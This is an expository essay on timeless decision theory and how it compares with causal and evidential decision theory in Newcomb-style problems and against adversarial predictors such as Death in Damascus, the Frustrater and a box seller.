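# Timeless decision theory and agents that set out to defeat predictions

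## Timeless decision theory, and three ways a prediction can be defeated

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice for agents whose decisions people or machines can predict. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) proposed it as an alternative to two long-debated theories. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act with the best expected outcome conditional on your doing it, which is roughly the act you would be gladdest to learn you had done. Under TDT, you choose something more abstract than an act, the output of the computation by which you decide, and you assume the same output will occur wherever that computation runs, including in the mind of someone predicting you.

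The puzzle behind timeless decision theory (TDT) involves a predictor with no ill will. In real life, people often predict each other in order to win, and people who hear a prediction about themselves sometimes try to defeat it. Whether TDT's advice is sensible in such situations depends on details that matter little in the original puzzle.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in 1969. You face two boxes and may take Box B alone or both. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor studied you earlier. She put the million in Box B if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. Nothing you do now can change what is in it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017)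 gives her a record of 99% correct predictions.

| | She expected you to take only B | She expected you to take both |
|---|---|---|
| You take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of CDT takes both boxes because the choice cannot causally affect *q*, the probability that B is full. Taking only B is worth $1,000,000 × *q*, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. People who reason this way usually get only $1,000, because the predictor foresaw their reasoning.

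A follower of EDT takes only B. Given that you take only B, there is a 99% chance that B is full, so the expected payoff is $990,000. Given that you take both boxes, there is a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000, so the expected payoff is $11,000.

A timeless agent also takes only B, and her figures here are the same $990,000 and $11,000, but her reason is different. The predictor made the forecast by working through the agent's own way of deciding, so if that leads the agent to take only B, the predictor very probably forecast that choice. With these payoffs, taking only B has the higher expected value if the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

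Evidential and timeless reasoning favour different choices in a case that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda. In a blind clinical trial, a pseudo-random procedure gives you one of two sodas. One produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, the other for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda later receives $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Of the earlier subjects who ate chocolate, 90% had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda. A follower of EDT eats chocolate, because he expects $900,000 given that he eats chocolate and $101,000 given that he eats vanilla. Followers of CDT and TDT eat vanilla and receive the $1,000. The soda influences the decision, but the procedure that assigned it didn't depend on a prediction of what each subject would decide, so a timeless agent has no reason to think that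 it would have drunk a different soda if it decided differently.

Philosophers remain split over whether missing out on the million counts against causal decision theory (CDT). Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whom Yudkowsky quotes, argued that a predictor who rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich, but that this doesn't show what is rational. Yudkowsky replies that the predictor considers only which boxes you will take, not how you decide, so someone who takes only box B out of superstition does as well as someone who reasoned it out. He adds that an agent who follows CDT and hears of the game early enough will gladly bind himself to take one box, and so wishes for a disposition that CDT condemns at the moment of choice. James Joyce, who defends CDT, accepts that the wish is reasonable but denies that it settles anything. He argues that you can envy the options of someone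 the predictor expected to refuse the thousand, and still be right to take the thousand given the options you have.

### One computation, run in two places

The timeless argument depends mainly on the claim that the agent and the predictor's model of her are, in the relevant sense, the same computation. Yudkowsky explains this with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both multiplying 678 by 987. You may know exactly how both machines start out and still not know the answer. If you then see 669,186 on the Mongolian display, you know that the other display shows the same number, even though no signal passed between them and you had already taken their starting states into account. The displays still share the result of the multiplication, so Yudkowsky adds that result to his causal diagram as a separate node, with an arrow to each display. The node represents your uncertainty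 about a piece of arithmetic, not a physical cause, but for purposes of inference that uncertainty behaves like uncertainty about a common cause.

He then replaces the calculators with Andy, an uploaded human or some other mind that runs on copyable hardware. Andy arrives at 7 a.m., and the experimenters copy him and his surroundings, run the copy through Newcomb's problem, and fill box B if the copy takes only B. At 8 a.m. the original Andy chooses. He cannot affect what the copy did, but the two are runs of one program on the same input, so he must make the same choice, just as 678 × 987 must have the same value in Mongolia and on Neptune. If he treats the contents of the box as settled while he varies his own choice, he is imagining a world in which the same computation gives two answers.

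This is also the basis of Yudkowsky's main complaint against CDT. When a causal agent sees another player take one box, he infers that the box is full. He doesn't make the same inference from his own choice, and this exception can cost him money. Suppose the predictor has filled box B in 63 of the last 100 games, and a third button takes both boxes and adds a $100 bet that pays $500 if B is full. Going by the record, a causal agent may value the bet at 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215 and press the button. But the predictor foresaw that he would take box A and left B empty. He loses the $100 because he estimated the chance that B was full from the record instead of from a prediction of his own choice.

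The decision rule follows fairly directly. The agent goes through the possible outputs of the computation she is now running. For each one she supposes that every faithful run of the computation returns it, and works out the expected utility of the world that results. Then she returns the output with the highest figure. An earlier blog post by the same author, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, has the rule as a formula:

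choose the *A* that maximises Σ U(*O*) × P(this computation yields *A* □→ *O* | rest of the universe)

The sum runs over the outcomes *O*, U(*O*) is the utility of each, and the box-and-arrow sign means "if this were so, that would follow". To evaluate the sum, we perform "surgery" on a causal diagram: we set one variable by hand, cut its links to its causes, and work out the consequences. A causal agent performs surgery on her physical act, while a timeless agent performs it on the result of the computation, which is upstream of both her act and the predictor's model. An evidential agent performs no surgery and just updates on what she has done.

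The argument is easiest to make when the predictor has an exact copy of the agent, but few predictors do. A predictor can also take shortcuts, as in Yudkowsky's example of the schoolboy Gauss, who knew that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one by one. A predictor who leaves out the parts of your thinking that make no difference, such as your noticing the colour of the walls, may arrive at your answer as reliably as a full simulation would. When the predictor's method is very reliable but not perfect, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction, with some probability of error, and concedes that the reasoning is "somewhat ad-hoc". Yudkowsky and Soares later named this relation subjunctive dependence; "logical link" is a plainer term. Linked outputs can differ, so a machine that computes your answer and prints the opposite is linked to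 you as tightly as one that prints the answer itself.

Yudkowsky accepts an oddity here. A deterministic computation has only one output, so all but one of the alternatives the agent weighs are logically impossible. She can weigh them because she does not yet know which one will turn out to be real, and telling her may cause problems.

### What the 2010 theory leaves open

Yudkowsky states the rule in words and puts off the formal algorithm. He wants to add "some significant extra steps", related to Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, and he thinks a worked problem would best show why they are needed. The only section that follows is about free will, determinism and control, and the manuscript ends without the algorithm.

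A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once you are confident that you will make it. TDT's choice in Newcomb's problem, taking only box B, fails the usual version of this test. Once you are sure that you will take only B, you are also nearly sure that B is full, so taking A as well looks better. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that adding Jeffrey's procedure to EDT yields a theory that takes both boxes. So the missing steps must have been some variant of the test, but we don't know which. This gap matters when the predictor is hostile. A burglar who grows confident that he will leave by the east door, and who knows that the guard can predict him, has a reason to prefer the west door. The same reasoning applies to the west door, so if the guard is good enough, neither choice is ratifiable.

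Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) is in effect the successor to TDT. An FDT agent asks which output of her decision function would yield the best outcome, which is nearly the 2010 rule. Yudkowsky and Soares list the 2010 manuscript among several earlier works with similar ideas, and they claim that FDT agents don't need ratification procedures. The two rules pick the same option in most cases, but a verdict in the FDT paper does not necessarily follow from TDT with its missing steps filled in.

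For one broad class of problems, Yudkowsky gave a method that anyone can use to find TDT's answer to a new case. In these problems, the payoffs depend on the agent only through the choices she makes or would make, and she knows how they depend on those choices. TDT then agrees with an imaginary agent called Gloria, who lists the possible choices, works out the expected payoff to people who choose each one, and takes the choice with the highest.

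Outside that class, the answer depends on how one draws the diagram, and *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists things its author could not yet draw with confidence. These include computations that depend on other computations or correlate with them uncertainly, and computations that reason about others in the abstract without simulating them, as security guards and card players do. In the discussion under the post, a reply evidently by the same author (it mentions "the open problems I listed") limits the original theory to dilemmas in which the predictor's behaviour "is just a direct transform of your behavior". Claims about what TDT recommends are therefore sometimes calculations and sometimes conjectures about how the theory would have been extended.

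The manuscript does contain a hostile predictor, but he punishes people for the decision theory they follow, whatever they choose. In Yudkowsky's story, he examines a woman named Quenya at 7 a.m. to find out whether she follows a certain decision theory, Q. If she does, he leaves box B empty; if not, he fills it. Her choice of boxes doesn't affect what he does, so everyone in this game takes both, and the followers of Q end up with less money. Yudkowsky grants that anyone can invent a predictor who punishes the adherents of a given theory, but argues that doing badly against such a predictor is no mark against the theory.

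That excuse does not cover an ordinary adversarial predictor, who forecasts the choice itself and arranges for it to turn out badly, whatever theory the agent follows. If he predicts that a causal agent and a timeless agent will choose the same door, he makes that door a bad choice for both. By Yudkowsky's own standard, an agent that does systematically worse than others against such a predictor can be faulted for it.

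### Guards, children and card players

Talk of defeating a prediction runs together three situations that call for separate treatment.

The burglar from earlier has to leave a building by the east exit or the west exit, and a single guard can watch only one. A guard who is good at thinking like a burglar will stand at whichever exit this burglar chooses. The burglar never hears the forecast, and he wants it to be false only so that he can get away. The guard's position matches the burglar's choice much as the copy's choice matches Andy's, but a match hurts the agent here, whereas in Newcomb's problem it would have benefited him, so Gloria's list has a bad figure beside each exit.

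Suppose a mother tells her small daughter that she will pick the strawberry ice cream, and the girl, who likes strawberry, takes lemon. Nobody is working against the girl. She wants the forecast to be false, and she can make it false because she has heard it. She takes whichever of the two flavors her mother doesn't name. Her mother may understand this perfectly and still have no true forecast to announce, although she could say "strawberry" and keep a slip of paper in her pocket that says "lemon". An agent who behaves like the girl is counterpredictive. For a timeless agent, a reliable announcement also raises the difficulty about impossible alternatives, since her way of weighing options relied on not knowing what she would decide.

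Yudkowsky considers a plan to trick Newcomb's predictor, in which a causal agent who will play five rounds intends to take one box in the first four and both in the fifth. The plan fails because the predictor can see that he will have no reason to take only one box in the fifth round, so she will leave the opaque box empty in that round. That removes his reason to take only one box in the fourth round, and so on back to the first. Forming an intention and then dropping it does not help either. Yudkowsky once knew a rabbi who avoided a red light by driving through a petrol station, and who considered this acceptable so long as he meant to buy petrol when he turned in. But the kind of predictor Yudkowsky has in mind forecasts what you end up doing, whatever you intended earlier. The girl can defeat her mother's prediction only because she hears it before she acts, and the causal agent has no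 such advantage.

In poker, the agent has to make the prediction. Another player raises, and you must decide whether he has the hand to justify it. He likes to bet heavily when the others think he is weak and sit quietly when they think he is strong. Suppose you conclude that he does the opposite of what you expect, and so you reverse your expectation. He may have anticipated that too. Unlike the girl, he has not heard the forecast, so he has to guess it from your past play or by imagining himself in your seat. Each of you then has a rough model of the other, and that model includes the other's rough model of you. How much TDT adds depends on why he bluffs. If he bluffs out of habit, say on one hand in five, his bet has no logical link to your reasoning and you can treat it as a chance event. If he bluffs because he has followed your reasoning to its end, your decision to call or fold is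 also partly a decision about what he was responding to when he raised.

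## Choosing when the opponent acts against your predicted choice

A timeless agent needs no special rule for an opponent. A burglar choosing an exit, for example, reasons about a guard who predicts her choice as she would about Newcomb's predictor. If her computation returns "east", the guard has foreseen it and is standing at the east exit. She therefore evaluates each exit on the assumption that he is waiting there.

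### Death in Damascus

Philosophers mostly study this kind of opponent through an old story, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned into a decision problem in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man rides to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

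Yudkowsky and Soares assign dollar values to the outcomes in the story. Death keeps an appointment book of people, days and places, and he predicts perfectly where each person will be. You die if you are where the book sends him; otherwise you survive, which you value at $1,000,000. You have just met Death in Damascus, and you can stay there or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
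|---|---|---|
| You stay | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| You flee | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

A timeless agent needs to consider only two of the four cells. If her computation returns "stay", Death goes to Damascus and she gets nothing. If it returns "flee", Death goes to Aleppo, and she dies there after paying $1,000 for the journey. So she stays. Her payoff depends only on which city she chooses, so Gloria's method applies and TDT gives the same answer as FDT. An evidential agent also stays, because fleeing would be a sure sign that Death is in Aleppo.

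Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, draw an arrow from the FDT agent's decision algorithm to Death's location, just as they draw one to the prediction in Newcomb's problem. They keep the arrow even if Death knows nothing about how the agent thinks and only looks up the location in a book, provided the book is a reliable guide to what she will do. A later section discusses the dispute over whether such a book depends on her algorithm.

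Death need not be perfect. Suppose he predicts correctly with probability *r*, whichever city you choose. Then a timeless agent reckons as follows:

- staying is worth (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000
- fleeing is worth (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Staying is better by exactly $1,000 for every value of *r*. With Death 99% accurate, for example, the figures are $10,000 and $9,000.

The answer can change if Death is better at predicting one choice than the other. If he is right about stayers with probability *r*ₛ and about fleers with probability *r*ᶠ, fleeing is better when (*r*ₛ − *r*ᶠ) × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000. The timeless agent therefore flees if *r*ₛ is more than 0.1 percentage points higher than *r*ᶠ. For example, if Death catches 99% of stayers and 98% of fleers, staying is worth $10,000 and fleeing is worth $19,000.

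These must be the rates at which Death predicts *her*, which may differ from his record with other people. Perhaps he was wrong about one in ten of the people who fled, because those people changed their minds on a whim at the city gate. If she flees because she has calculated that fleeing is better, Death can follow that calculation as well as she can. She would have better reason to flee if his mistakes had a cause that her reasoning doesn't affect, such as smudged ink on the Aleppo pages.

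### How a causal agent deliberates

A causal agent holds Death's destination fixed while he compares the two cities. Let *q* be his credence that Death will be in Damascus. He values staying at (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 and fleeing at *q* × $1,000,000 − $1,000. The two are equal when *q* = 0.5005, so he prefers to stay if *q* is lower and to flee if it is higher.

But *q* depends on what he expects to do. Suppose he is 90% sure that he will stay. Death predicts perfectly, so the man is also 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth $100,000 to him and fleeing is worth $899,000, so he decides to flee. But now he expects Death to be in Aleppo, so staying looks better. As Gibbard and Harper put it, "Thinking he will do one is reason for doing the other."

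Gibbard and Harper thought that a theory should give exactly this unstable verdict, since neither choice is ratifiable. Later causalists have tried to do better. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual process in which the agent keeps adjusting how likely he thinks he is to choose each act. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives the rule: the probability of an act rises in proportion to how much better the act currently looks than its rival. With the figures above, the probability of fleeing changes at a rate proportional to

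value of fleeing − value of staying = 2,000,000*q* − 1,001,000

An agent who starts out 90% sure that he will stay expects fleeing to be worth $799,000 more than staying, so he becomes more inclined to flee. As he does, *q* falls and the difference shrinks, until it reaches zero at *q* = 0.5005. This point is stable because if he then leans slightly more towards Damascus, Aleppo looks better and *q* falls back to 0.5005.

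James Joyce, who endorses a version of this process, argues that the agent learns something when he finds that fleeing looks better. He regards himself as someone who does what looks better, so the finding is evidence about where he will go, and therefore about where Death is. He gets this evidence without effort, and he ought to use all such evidence before he acts. On this view, the agent who rushes off to Aleppo after one round of calculation is mainly wrong to stop so early, rather than wrong in how he applies causal decision theory (CDT).

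At the resting point he gives 50.05% to staying and 49.95% to fleeing. That is a state of belief, and causalists disagree about what he should then do. Skyrms's agent can choose only the plain acts of staying and fleeing, so he remains undecided. Frank Arntzenius, who has a similar account, holds, according to Levinstein and Soares, that CDT tells the agent what to believe at the end of deliberation and is silent about which act is rational. Joyce permits either act. If the agent has some device for picking at random, he can also let it choose for him with those probabilities, though Death foresees what an ordinary device will do and meets him anyway. (A coin that Death cannot foresee changes the problem, as the next section explains.)

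Deliberational CDT answers the charge that a causal agent must keep changing his mind until morning, but it is less successful against the complaint that he wastes money. An agent who deliberates this way dies for certain and pays for the journey 49.95% of the time, so he loses an average of $499.50 that the timeless agent keeps. The loss is small only because the fare is small. His probability of staying settles at ½ plus the fare divided by twice the value of his life, so if fleeing cost $200,000, he would still flee 40% of the time, paying the fare and dying anyway. A causalist can point out that, whichever city he chooses, he would have lived by choosing the other. That is true if we hold Death's destination fixed, but he knows in advance that he will never be in the city where he would have lived.

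A more serious difficulty is how he values his options. At the resting point, each city is worth 0.4995 × $1,000,000 = $499,500 to him. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $500,500 for the random device, but their own payoffs yield $499,500.) He believes he is going to die, but he chooses as if he had an even chance of survival, because his method requires him to evaluate each city while holding Death's location fixed.

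### The Frustrater

While the agent has only two cities to choose from, the inflated figure does limited harm, because he overvalues both about equally. It does more harm when he has a third option whose value doesn't depend on any prediction. Suppose a guide offers to take him beyond Death's reach for $600,000. He would survive and come out $400,000 ahead. But that is less than the inflated $499,500, so he turns the guide down and dies.

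*Why Take Both Boxes?* (Spencer and Wells, 2019) presents a case with this structure and smaller sums. You may take either an envelope that contains $40 or one of two closed boxes, A and B, which hold $100 between them. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, distributed the $100 between the boxes yesterday to frustrate you.

| The Frustrater predicted | Envelope | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|---|
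| You take A | $40 | $0 | $100 |
| You take B | $40 | $100 | $0 |
| You take the envelope | $40 | $50 | $50 |

Spencer and Wells hold that you should take the envelope, and they prove that a causal agent never does. The boxes together contain $100 whatever the Frustrater predicted, so the values the agent gives to A and B must add up to $100. At least one box is therefore worth $50 or more to the agent, while the envelope is worth only $40. Deliberation doesn't help, because the agent ends up undecided between A and B, values each at $50, and still passes over the envelope. If the Frustrater's predictions are nearly perfect, the agent gets almost nothing.

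When a timeless agent considers taking a box, she takes into account how the Frustrater responds to predicting that choice. If the prediction is right with probability *r*, a box is worth at most (1 − *r*) × $100 to her, and it is worth that much only if every mistaken prediction was that she would take the other box. The envelope holds $40, so she takes it whenever the Frustrater is more than 60% accurate about people who take boxes. At 90% accuracy, a box is worth at most $10 to her.

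Spencer and Wells rule out mixed strategies by supposing that the agent cannot randomise, or that the Frustrater can tell when she does and punishes her heavily. They also describe an everyday case without an opponent. A commuter can drive home on one of two highways or take the ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry today and the other is much slower, but she doesn't know which is which. She believes that other commuters think as she does. If she concludes that highway A is the better bet, so will they, and their traffic will probably make it the slow one. This has much the same effect as an opponent acting against her prediction, although nobody is trying to defeat it.

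The case is awkward for causalists because Spencer and Wells are two-boxers themselves. Causalists usually explain the wealth of one-boxers by luck in their circumstances, since the predictor has left more money in front of them. That explanation doesn't work for the Frustrater case, because every player has exactly $140 in front of them. Those who take the envelope go home richer because of what they chose.

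Spencer and Wells's own remedy is to restrict causal decision theory to cases in which it can guide the agent. They require her to maximise causal expected value only if she has what they call stable access to it, which means that she can know that some option maximises it, and can still know this if she supposes that she takes that option. She has stable access in Newcomb's problem, because even if she is sure that she will take both boxes, she still sees that taking both is worth $1,000 more. She lacks it in the Frustrater, because if she is sure that she will take A, she sees that B is better.

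This rule removes the Frustrater as a counterexample and keeps two-boxing, but it gives no guidance yet for the unstable cases. Spencer and Wells propose that the agent should then maximise the most causally fine-grained kind of expected value to which she has stable access, an idea they develop in separate work. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer build a hybrid of the two problems and conclude that it is very difficult to reconcile taking both boxes in one with taking the envelope in the other. A timeless agent avoids this difficulty because she takes one box in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater case for the same reason.

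### The adversarial offer

The causal agent in the Frustrater fails to gain $40, but a committed causal decision theorist may not see that as a problem. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) wanted a case in which such an agent voluntarily hands over money, even when the predictor has only modest ability.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each. You may buy one box or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted you would not buy, so if she predicted you would buy neither, both boxes contain $3. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and you both know this. You cannot randomize your choice in a way that she can't predict.

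Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the causal agent's credences that she predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and *p*₀ his credence that she predicted he would buy neither. A box contains money unless she predicted he would buy it, so by his credences the chance that box 1 is full is *p*₀ + *p*₂, and the chance that box 2 is full is *p*₀ + *p*₁. These chances add up to 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. He therefore values at least one box at $1.50 or more, expects a profit of at least 50 cents after paying for it, and buys it.

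But if he buys a box, there is a 75% chance that she predicted it and left the box empty. On average he gets 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar and loses 25 cents. Once he has paid, he accepts this figure, because he then treats his purchase as evidence of what she predicted. More deliberation would not have prevented the loss. He would end up equally inclined to buy either box, valuing each at $1.50, and buying one of them would always look better than buying nothing.

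A timeless agent values buying either box at −$0.25 and walking away at $0, so she declines, as does an evidential agent. A causalist may object that she is leaving money behind, and in a sense she is. If the seller's mistakes about people who decline fall evenly on the two boxes, each box she leaves has an 87.5% chance of containing $3. But she cannot profit from this, because if her computation returned "buy box 1", the seller would probably have left box 1 empty. In Newcomb's problem, the causalist attributes one-boxers' better results to the fuller boxes they are offered. He can't explain the better results of people who decline this way, because although they tend to face fuller boxes than buyers do, they take nothing from them.

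The seller can profit with much lower accuracy if she reduces the prize. Suppose she is right only 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The causal agent still values at least one box at $1.05 or more, so he still buys. On average, he receives 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 and she makes 5.5 cents per sale.

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the story to make the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her 20 cents. He could refuse on both days and lose nothing. But on Monday he treats Tuesday's choice as he would treat somebody else's, and he expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents by it. Paying 20 cents seems better to him, so he pays.

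A similar quirk appears in *Frustration and Delay*, in which one of two boxes contains $1,000,000. You can take either box now, or you can accept $1,000 and choose a box in five minutes. The experimenters have already scanned your brain to predict which box you will end up taking, and they have put the money in the other one to frustrate you. The causal agent expects that if he waits, his later self will pick the empty box, so he values waiting at $1,000. He values taking one of the boxes now at $500,000 or more, so he turns down the $1,000, opens a box and finds it empty.

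### Replies on behalf of causal decision theory

A causalist might deny that anyone can predict him well enough to run such a scheme. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller needs only to beat chance, and that most people are predictable enough for that even when being predictable hurts them. They mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that, over a reported 2.2 million rounds, had won 61% more often than it lost. The objection is even weaker if the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code. The causalist would then have to claim that such a program cannot follow CDT at all, which is a strange implication for a general theory of choice.

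He might instead call the cases irrelevant because they fall outside the conditions the theory is meant for. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit that they can say little to someone who really holds this view. But the view is awkward for a theory whose best-known verdict is about a choice between boxes that a predictor has filled.

The causalist can reasonably defend changing his mind in Newcomb's problem, but the same defence does not justify losing 20 cents in the adversarial offer. In Newcomb's problem, he would bind himself to one box in advance but takes both if he is still free to, because his decision could affect the contents of the box at the earlier time and cannot at the later one. In the adversarial offer, the prediction is complete by Sunday, so his influence over it does not change between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer changes his mind only because he treats his present choice differently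 from his future ones. The defence also does not apply to the simple offer, where he makes only one decision.

Requiring choices to be ratifiable does not help either. If you are sure you will buy one box, the other looks better, and if you are sure you will buy neither, both are probably full and you should buy one. So none of the three options is ratifiable. Some causalists say that you should take a ratifiable option if there is one and otherwise use expected value, but Spencer and Wells reply with a case from Skyrms. A predictor has put money under one or more of three shells, J, K and L. If she predicted J, there is $1 under J and nothing under the other two. If she predicted K or L, there is $9 under the shell she predicted, $10 under the other of those two, and nothing under J. Only J is ratifiable, so an agent who follows the causalists' rule takes J and receives about $1, while an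 agent who picks K or L receives about $9.

Under another repair, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call policy-CDT, the agent follows on Tuesday the plan he would have bound himself to on Monday. This saves the 20 cents, since a plan of refusing both offers is better than a plan of paying on Monday. But the seller has already made her prediction before the agent would choose his plan, so policy-CDT still buys a box when there is only the single offer. Oddly, policy-CDT can also make a choice depend on an unrelated earlier decision. Suppose you decide whether to eat a peppermint on Thursday, the predictor scans you on Friday, and you face Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If the relevant plan is the one you would have made before your first decision, you should take one box, because that plan precedes the scan. Without the peppermint decision, your first decision comes after the scan, so you should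 take both.

The best repair that Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss lets the agent hold a range of credences about what is in the boxes, rather than a single one. The range includes a credence on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is probably empty, and the agent judges each option by the credence that is worst for it. Each box then looks like a bad purchase, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is worth $1,000 more on every credence in the range.

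The same method works on the earlier cases. If the agent's range runs from near-certainty that Death is in Damascus to near-certainty that Death is in Aleppo, the worst case is about $0 for staying and about −$1,000 for fleeing, so the agent stays. In the Frustrater, the worst case for either box is about $0, so the agent takes the $40. A causalist can therefore reach the timeless agent's answers in all three problems without believing in logical links.

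The pessimism that protects him from an opponent also makes him cautious when he doesn't need to be. Suppose a stranger with no interest in the outcome has hidden $100 in one of two boxes, by some method the agent knows nothing about, and put an envelope with $40 beside them. Judging by the worst case, he treats his ignorance of the method as if it were an enemy and takes the envelope again. A timeless agent who has no reason to think the stranger was predicting her can treat each box as worth $50, so she chooses a box and does better on average.

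### Options that are worse whatever the opponent does

In some cases, no amount of pessimism solves the problem. In Levinstein and Soares's *Death on Olympus*, you can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to you. If you die on Olympus, you talk with the gods afterwards, which is worth $1,501 to you.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
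|---|---|---|---|
| You go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| You stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| You climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, you would do better in either city than on Olympus. Causalists say that the cities causally dominate Olympus, and every standard version of CDT forbids choosing a dominated option. The pessimistic version forbids it too, because an option that is worse in every column also has a lower minimum payoff. The causal agent therefore goes to one of the cities and gets $0. A timeless agent considers only the diagonal, where Death is in the place she chooses. There she gets $0 in either city and $500 on Olympus, so she chooses Olympus.

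Spencer and Wells describe a less mythical case. You press a white or a black button, and you win $100 if the predictor expected you to press the other one. You may use either hand, and using your right earns an extra $5. But the predictor has scanned only half of your brain, so she is 90% accurate about right-handed presses and 50% accurate about left-handed ones. Whichever button wins the $100, pressing it with your right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with your left. Yet people who use their right hand average 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15, while those who use their left average $50, so a timeless agent uses her left hand.

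Spencer and Wells do too, and they accept that the rule against causally dominated options is therefore false. The usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem rests on that rule, so they defend two-boxing with their principle about stable access instead. I think this is the hardest choice that hostile predictors force on causalists. They must either keep the dominance rule, and so use the right hand and go to Damascus or Aleppo, or drop it and find another reason to take the extra $1,000.

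### Where an evidential agent pays

Evidential and timeless agents have made the same choices against every opponent so far, but they can choose differently against a hostile predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a blackmail letter. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how you would respond to a letter. She sends the letter only if either the house is sound and you will pay her $1,000, or the house has termites and you will not pay. You have now received the letter, which explains all this.

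An evidential agent who gets the letter pays, because the house is certainly sound if he pays, for a loss of $1,000, and certainly has termites if he refuses, for a loss of $1,000,000. A follower of FDT refuses, because her decision affects when letters arrive but has no effect on termites. Suppose one house in a hundred is infested. Everyone then loses $10,000 on average to termites, but people who pay lose another $990 on average to the predictor, who writes to them whenever their house is sound. Causal agents also refuse, so the predictor makes money only from evidential agents.

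### How much the timeless agent saves

The table compares average results in four of these cases. The predictor is perfect in all of them except the adversarial offer, where she is 75% accurate. In Death in Damascus, the causal agent follows his resting-point probabilities. The last column gives the most an agent could have won if the predictor had been wrong.

| | Timeless agent | Causal agent | Best result against a mistaken predictor |
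|---|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | $0 | −$499.50 | $1,000,000 |
| The Frustrater | $40 | $0 | $100 |
| Adversarial offer | $0 | −$0.25 | $2 |
| Death on Olympus | $500 | $0 | $1,000 |

In every row, the timeless agent does better than the causal agent but falls well short of the last column. She accounts for the opponent by foreseeing his reply to each of her options and taking the one that leaves her best off after he replies. This doesn't make his forecast less accurate, so Death still finds her and the Frustrater still keeps her from getting the $100. How much she saves depends on whether she has an option he cannot spoil, such as an envelope, a refusal or a conversation with the gods.

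An FDT agent can do more against an opponent who acts only when he expects to profit. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Causal and evidential agents pay once the program is running, so she starts it. An FDT agent reasons that if its algorithm returned "refuse", the blackmailer would have foreseen this and left it alone. It therefore refuses, and a perfect predictor never blackmails it. A less accurate blackmailer can have more success. If she wrongly targets agents who refuse in 0.09% of cases, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the agent still refuses. Once the error rate exceeds 0.1%, paying is cheaper and the agent pays.

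Neither Death nor the burglar's guard has such a motive for her to remove. If both exits are equally convenient and the guard never errs, TDT gives the burglar no reason to prefer either one.

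## Randomising against a predictor

The burglar can also toss a coin, leaving by the east exit on heads and the west exit on tails. A guard who knows exactly how she thinks but cannot predict the toss will then stand at the wrong exit half the time.

### Matching pennies

Game theorists call her situation matching pennies. You and an opponent each put down a penny, heads up or tails up, without seeing the other's. He wins a dollar from you if the pennies match, and you win a dollar from him if they differ.

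| | He shows heads | He shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| You show heads | −$1 | $1 |
| You show tails | $1 | −$1 |

If you always show heads and he knows it, you lose every round. Suppose instead that you show heads with probability *p*. When he shows heads you average (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* dollars, and when he shows tails you average 2*p* − 1. Unless *p* = ½, one of these averages is negative, and he can choose the side that produces it. At *p* = ½ you average $0 whatever he does. He can hold you to $0 by doing the same, so game theorists call $0 the value of the game.

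A mixed strategy is a choice made by chance, with probabilities the player sets. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which states that such strategies give a definite value to every game in which two players have finitely many options and one player's gain is the other's loss. One player has a mixed strategy that earns her at least this value on average, whatever her opponent does, and her opponent has one that stops her from averaging more. She could therefore announce her probabilities in advance and lose nothing, because an opponent could exploit her only by predicting which option chance will select.

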